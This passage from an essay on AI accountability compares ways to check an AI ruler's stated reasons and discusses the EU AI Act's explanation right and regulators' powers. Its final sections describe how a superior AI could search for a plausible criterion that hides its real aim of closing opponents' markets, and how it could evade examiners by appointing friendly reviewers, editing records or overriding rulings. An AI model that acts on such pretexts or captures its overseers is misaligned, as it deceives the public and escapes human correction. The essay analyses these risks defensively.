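| Reasons as commitments | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced; the ruler must only act consistently with it |
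| Public criteria only | Enforced if the criteria are good | Not enforced | Enforced if nothing else can enter the decision |
| Matched cases | Not enforced | Not enforced | Enforced for the factors that examiners test |
| Power to reverse | Enforced | Only if the record reveals disbelief | Only if reviewers have access to how the ruler decided |

The town can enforce consistency by comparing the ruler's decisions, without knowing what the ruler believes. It can enforce the motivation requirement only if it controls or can examine the decision process. The same is true of full disclosure, because nobody can tell whether a list of operative reasons is complete without some way of finding missing ones.

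Belief is the hardest to enforce directly, but a ruler's other conduct can be good evidence of what he believes. If the ruler in case C stores his own grain in the market's cellar, he probably doesn't expect a flood. Examiners could check an AI system in a similar way. If it publishes a flood risk of 12 per cent but uses 2 per cent when it decides where to put sandbags, its own estimate doesn't support the closure it is arguing for.

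### What European law provides

The European Union's AI Act gives people a limited right to an explanation. Article 86 lets them ask how a listed high-risk AI system contributed to a decision about them that was based on its output (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that assess borrowers, job applicants and claims for public benefits. It does not mention closing markets, so the riverside traders would probably have no such right.

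It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves Article 86 unchanged. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk will apply to the listed systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading people have had the right since August. But until December 2027, a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk because the classification rules do not yet apply.

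Even then, Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to match what caused the output. A bank could in good faith pass on an explanation that leaves out a deciding factor, as explanations often did in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, which can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the Act. But Article 86 itself doesn't give anyone the power to reverse the loan refusal.

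The Act gives regulators more access than it gives the people affected. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, which developers build for many different uses, and can request access to their source code. The 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office order companies to provide access to certain systems built on these models and to explain them. The Office can also appoint outside auditors. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them, so a promise to allow regular external evaluation could become enforceable. But regulators would use these powers to check whether companies comply with the Act, not whether every stated reason was the real one. The Office's new powers also don't cover some systems that police, border authorities and courts use, and these systems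 are among the most coercive.

### When the ruler is abler than its examiners

All these checks assume that examiners can notice when something is wrong. A far more capable ruler could look for a respectable reason that happens to produce the result it wants. Suppose the town has eight markets, the opposition uses two of them, and any plausible safety criterion has an even chance of closing each market, independently of the others. A given criterion then has a 1 in 256 chance of closing exactly those two.

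| Plausible criteria the ruler can think of | Chance that at least one closes exactly the opposition's two markets |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

A superintelligence could publish the criterion it found, apply it to all eight markets and use nothing else in the decision. If the criterion is sound, a reviewing body would find a sufficient reason for the decision. Comparing matched cases would not reveal the hidden ground, because changing who meets at a market would not change how the criterion applies to it. The hidden ground influenced only the choice of criterion, so examiners would have to test that earlier step by changing who meets where before the system proposes its criteria.

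Longer commitments make the search harder. If the same criterion must also produce the desired result for eight more markets, only 1 in 65,536 criteria will qualify, and a ruler with 1,000 to choose from has about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding one. But with a million, it would almost certainly succeed. Schauer notes that courts commit themselves to results in future cases whose details they can't foresee. That ignorance protects the public, because nobody can tailor a reason to cases they can't predict. A superintelligence might be able to predict many more of those cases.

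The town can do better by removing choices from the ruler than by trying to work out how it thinks. If eight sites are equally suitable for floodwater, a public lottery can choose between them, and the ruler's motives have no effect on the draw. The ruler must not run the lottery, as Plato's rulers did, or decide alone which sites enter it. The town could also exclude the ruler from decisions about elections and about the places where its opponents meet, much as judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest. However, a lottery ignores small differences between sites, and a less capable official who replaces the ruler may judge a flood badly.

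A ruler that controls its examiners can evade them without being clever. It can appoint friendly reviewers, cut their budget, edit the record or tell the guards to carry out an order the examiners have cancelled. European regulators can fine a company because the governments behind them are more powerful than it is. Regulators would not have that advantage over a superintelligence that ran the government. The town would therefore have to put the records, the examiners' appointments and the power to carry out their rulings beyond the system's reach before giving it the ruler's powers, because afterwards the town might need the system's permission.
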